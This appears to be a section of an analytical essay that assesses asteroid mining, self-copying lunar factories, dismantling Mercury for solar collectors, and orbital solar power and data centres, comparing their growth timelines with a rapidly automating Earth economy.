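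Copper gains the least from these new sources. Freeport's 360,000 tonnes a year would be 1.6% of today's world mine output. If output doubled every year for five years, a new source would have to be 32 times as large to supply the same share.

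## Materials and energy from space

A kilometre-wide metal asteroid could hold more platinum than people have ever mined, and the Sun gives out about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Companies could bring some of the metal back to Earth, but this would be profitable only for the most expensive metals. Robots could also stay in space and build factories and solar collectors from the materials they find there. Industry in space could in principle outgrow industry on Earth, but it would start from almost nothing.

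### The price of a tonne from an asteroid

At SpaceX's list price, a Falcon 9 launch costs roughly $4,000 per kilogram delivered to low Earth orbit. Platinum sells for about $60,000 a kilogram, so each kilogram of mining equipment would have to bring back about 70 grams of platinum to cover its own launch. Nickel sells for about $15.50 a kilogram, so the same equipment would have to bring back 260 kilograms of it. Copper costs about as much as nickel, so bringing back either metal is hardly worthwhile.

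Launch is also the cheap part. Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, considered a 150-kilogram spacecraft that mines for 100 days on a trip of about a year. At current costs, they put the craft at $1 million per kilogram to build and only $35,000 per kilogram to transport, which they double to allow for landing the platinum on Earth. The mass it brings back is

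spacecraft mass × f × t × r

where f is the rock processed per second by each kilogram of spacecraft, t is the mining time and r is the share of platinum in the rock, which they set at 10 parts per million. The table compares the value of f they need for a profit with the value they consider reasonable for mining water on an asteroid.

| | Rate needed for a profit | Rate assumed for water |
|---|---|---|
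| Rock per second per kg of spacecraft | 350 grams | 0.23 grams |
| Platinum returned | 4.5 tonnes | 3 kg |
| Cost per tonne of platinum | $37 million | $56 billion |

To make a profit, the craft would have to process its own mass in rock every three seconds, then carry home 30 times its own mass. Hein and colleagues assume that sails pushed by sunlight or the solar wind would move this cargo without propellant. The costs exclude about $800 million for developing the craft.

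Nickel is much easier to extract, because it makes up several per cent of a metal asteroid, but it still has to be transported. With the same load and mass-produced spacecraft costing $10,000 per kilogram, each kilogram of nickel delivered would cost about $2,700, more than 170 times the price of nickel.

Platinum mining in space would benefit from richer ore than is found on Earth. *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) cites 100 to 187 parts per million of platinum-group metals in iron meteorites, compared with 4 to 10 in good ore on Earth. The Californian company AstroForge plans to attach a spacecraft to an iron-rich asteroid with magnets, vaporise the surface with lasers, refine the metal to about 60% purity and return it to Earth behind a heat shield.

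Vaporising iron takes about 8 megajoules per kilogram. Extracting a tonne of platinum-group metals from iron that contains 100 parts per million of them requires vaporising 10,000 tonnes, which would take about 9 megawatts of laser light for 100 days. The solar arrays of the International Space Station produce about 0.2 megawatts.

Nobody knows whether the asteroids are that rich, either. *Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony* (2026) notes that Psyche, the largest asteroid classed as metallic, may be a mixture of metal and rock. For carbon-rich asteroids, *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (2025) calls for more sample-return missions to check which meteorites come from which asteroids.

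Bringing platinum back from space in large amounts would also lower its price. In Hein and colleagues' model, ten missions a year would cut the price by more than half if mines on Earth kept producing as before. If mines instead cut their output by a kilogram for every kilogram from space, the price would stay the same and the company could break even within a year. Hein and colleagues think mines would cut their output by less than that, and conclude that the business is profitable only under a narrow set of conditions.

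Nachtrieb and Smith expect early asteroid miners to make very large profits before the price of platinum-group metals falls from $60 million a tonne to $11 million. But they derive their low mining cost from AstroForge's projected profit margin of about 85%, so their model is not evidence that asteroid mining would be cheap. Cheap platinum-group metals would be useful, especially iridium for electrolysers, but the whole market is only about 400 tonnes a year, or $24 billion.

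### What has come back so far

Space agencies have brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material. Japan's Hayabusa returned less than a milligram in 2010, and Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams in 2020. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams in 2023, after a seven-year mission that cost more than $1 billion. China's Tianwen-2, which launched in May 2025, is due to deliver another sample in late 2027.

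No company has returned material from an asteroid. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the best-known asteroid-mining start-ups of the 2010s, changed owners in 2018 and 2019 before either had sent a spacecraft to an asteroid. AstroForge launched a scout called Odin in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it. The company's next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, has been delayed from 2026 to 2027, according to AstroForge's website, and would make the first commercial rendezvous with an asteroid.

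Nachtrieb and Smith put the cost of AstroForge's first spacecraft at about $3.5 million, compared with a typical $95 million for a space agency. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company's Autonomy-1 mission would need no commands from the ground after separating from the rocket. Full automation would make such savings routine, but it wouldn't reduce the energy needed to vaporise 10,000 tonnes of iron.

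### A lunar factory that copies itself

Robots that build things in space avoid the cost of bringing metal home. A NASA summer study in 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into basalt paving, dig up more soil for a chemical plant and assemble new machines under a canopy of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that the seed could make another 100 tonnes of its own parts each year, using about 1.7 megawatts. (A later version of the idea, in *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, starts with 10 tonnes and grows to 100 before it copies itself.)

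The factory's closure is the share of itself that it can make. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of product to supply every element it needed.

| Mix of elements in the product | Elements | Soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Factory designed for the Moon | 18 | 45 kg |
| "Demandite", the average US material | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry in detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

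In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90% of the mass. The last few per cent take so much more soil because some elements are very scarce on the Moon. Lunar soil is 13% iron, 20% silicon and 7% aluminium but contains only 14 parts per million of copper, about a quarter of the level in the Earth's crust. A lunar factory would therefore have to use aluminium for most of its wiring from the start.

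The team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%. Freitas and Zachary suggest that these "vitamin parts" could include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

They also calculate that output could reach a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18. This assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one, which gives continuous growth of 100% a year. If each factory worked only on its own copy, output would double once a year and reach about 50,000 tonnes after ten years, including a year to set up the seed.

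If industry on the Moon produced a million tonnes a year, importing even 4% of that as parts would mean shipping 40,000 tonnes from Earth. Landing one kilogram on the Moon requires putting about four kilograms into low Earth orbit, so those parts would require launching about 160,000 tonnes a year, compared with the few thousand tonnes the world launches now.

### Starting with cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a first set of machines on the Moon with a total mass of only 7.7 tonnes. These would make heavier, cruder machines from impure alloys, and each later generation would improve on the last. The team expects the lunar factories to make 90% of their own electronics by the third generation, then 95%, 99% and 100% by the sixth.

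The fast version of the plan lands 41 tonnes in total and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At two years per generation, that is roughly one doubling a year. A slower version lands 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At today's launch prices, getting the 41 tonnes to low Earth orbit, along with what they need to reach the Moon, would cost about $650 million. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of developing the machines or operating them from Earth.

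Computer chips weigh very little, but Metzger and colleagues find that a growing lunar industry would soon need more of them than anyone could afford to launch. They therefore want chip-printing machines on the Moon by the fifth generation of equipment. One of today's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs around 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire proposed seed factory. Metzger and colleagues would accept basic chips, but making even those requires very pure chemicals and dust-free buildings.

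The speed also depends on manufacturing. The 3D printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, at which pace a generation could take ten years. The fast version needs about four times that rate, which the authors expect to reach by casting most parts in moulds. Factories that ran for 40% of the lunar month instead of 70% would end up less than a tenth as large.

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that setting up a self-supporting industry in space would take several decades. Much of that time would be spent developing capable robots, which would already be available under full automation. The first generations of robots would still have to learn to work with lunar dust and unfamiliar alloys.

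### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet would power machines that launch rock into space. Factories would turn the rock into collectors, which would beam energy back to Mercury to launch more rock.

"Eternity in Six Hours" models dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors that orbit the Sun. It assumes that a third of the sunlight reaching a collector arrives at Mercury as useful energy, and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting rock off the planet. Half of the rock becomes collectors weighing about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, and each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

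Sunlight at Mercury's distance is so strong that a collector would generate the energy used to lift and process its material in less than three days. The five-year wait therefore limits the growth rate, which can be calculated with the delay formula used for mines.

| Assumptions | Doubling time | Years to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 8.5 months | 36 |
| A tenth of the energy for lifting | 13.5 months | 60 |
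| One year of processing instead of five | 10 weeks | 10 |

The formula gives 36 years instead of 31 partly because it leaves out how Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. Starting with 100 square kilometres of panels would save less than five years.

The paper accounts for energy and processing time but assumes that mines, launchers and factories multiply as fast as the collectors. This is a large omission, because in Binder's solar design the energy needed to build the factories slowed growth more than the energy needed to build the film. Five years per cycle might be long enough to build the factories too, but the paper doesn't show this.

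Heat is a bigger problem in the last few years of dismantling Mercury. Lifting nearly all of the planet in four years would take about 14 billion terawatts. If only 1% of that became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 2,100 °C to radiate it away, well above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 700 °C would stretch the work to about 150 years, unless the builders added enormous radiators. The authors mention only that cooling the core may be a problem.

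The early stages don't have this difficulty and would already supply a lot of energy. On the paper's assumptions, collectors made from about a billionth of Mercury would capture as much useful energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and they could be in orbit about 20 years after the first panels started working.

All these times start from the day the robots are ready. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task people can, but don't say how many machines there would be or how fast they would work. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI asks researchers to define a technology, specify the number, speed and physical tools of the AI workers, and then estimate how long those workers would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's work on solar power.

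Metzger and colleagues specify how many weeks of robot labour each machine takes to assemble. In their model, if the robots took three times as long, the mass landed on the Moon would rise from 41 to 83 tonnes, because more robots would have to come from Earth at the start.

### Solar power and data centres in orbit

A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets almost seven times as much sunlight over the year as one at a sunny site on the ground, and hardly needs batteries. The difficulty is getting the power to the ground. In 2023, a Caltech experiment in orbit sent microwave power across about 30 centimetres, enough to light two small lamps, and directed a detectable signal at a rooftop in California. NASA estimated in 2024 that electricity from two proposed designs for orbital solar power would cost 12 to 80 times as much as electricity from sources on the ground.

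Suppose a power satellite delivered 200 watts to the ground for each kilogram launched, far better than anything yet flown. Launch to low orbit alone would cost about $20 per watt, while a complete solar farm on the ground costs roughly $5 per average watt, not counting batteries. Matching the world's present energy use would take 90 million tonnes of satellites, and the launch industry would have to double about 15 times to launch that much in a year.

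Orbital data centres avoid the problem of beaming power because they only have to send down data. Chinese companies launched 12 linked computing satellites in May 2025. That November, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip and used it to run and train small language models. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

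Nachtrieb and Smith write in their paper on energy limits that companies planning data centres in space hope to use the vacuum for free cooling. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the data centres would need radiators, which wouldn't be free. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiators and about three square kilometres of solar cells.

Moving every data centre into orbit would free about 1.5% of the world's electricity, equal to eight days of growth in an economy that doubles every year. Computing would probably take a larger share of electricity under full automation, but factories on Earth would still have to make the chips, panels and rockets.

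### When space could help

The table assumes that industry on Earth doubles every year from now on. The lunar factory takes a year to set up and then also doubles every year. The Mercury project starts today and follows its authors' assumptions.

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Solar panels fill the Earth's land | 5–8 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 |
| Mercury collectors supply that much energy | 20 |
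| One lunar seed's output matches today's world steel output by weight | 25 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 44 |

Space industry would thus come too late to relieve the copper shortages of the first few doublings. It would even come late for Earth's energy limits, because an industry that starts with 100 tonnes in space can't catch up with one on Earth that is doubling just as fast. Platinum-group metals could be an exception if someone solves the mining problem within a few years.

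Waiting to launch the seed would shorten the gap. After seven doublings, an economy that still spent the same share of its output on rockets could launch several hundred thousand tonnes a year, enough to land a seed of about 100,000 tonnes on the Moon. Starting with a seed that large would save ten doublings there. Growth on Earth would still slow for a decade or more while the lunar industry caught up.

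Much of the energy would also have to stay in space, because power beamed to the Earth would face the same warming limit as fusion. Factories in orbit or on the Moon could use the energy without heating the Earth, and the sunlight that misses the Earth would allow energy use to double about 31 more times.

Slower growth would leave much more time. If energy use grew by 15% a year, it would take about 60 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth. In that time, even a single lunar seed that doubled every two years could match today's steel output.
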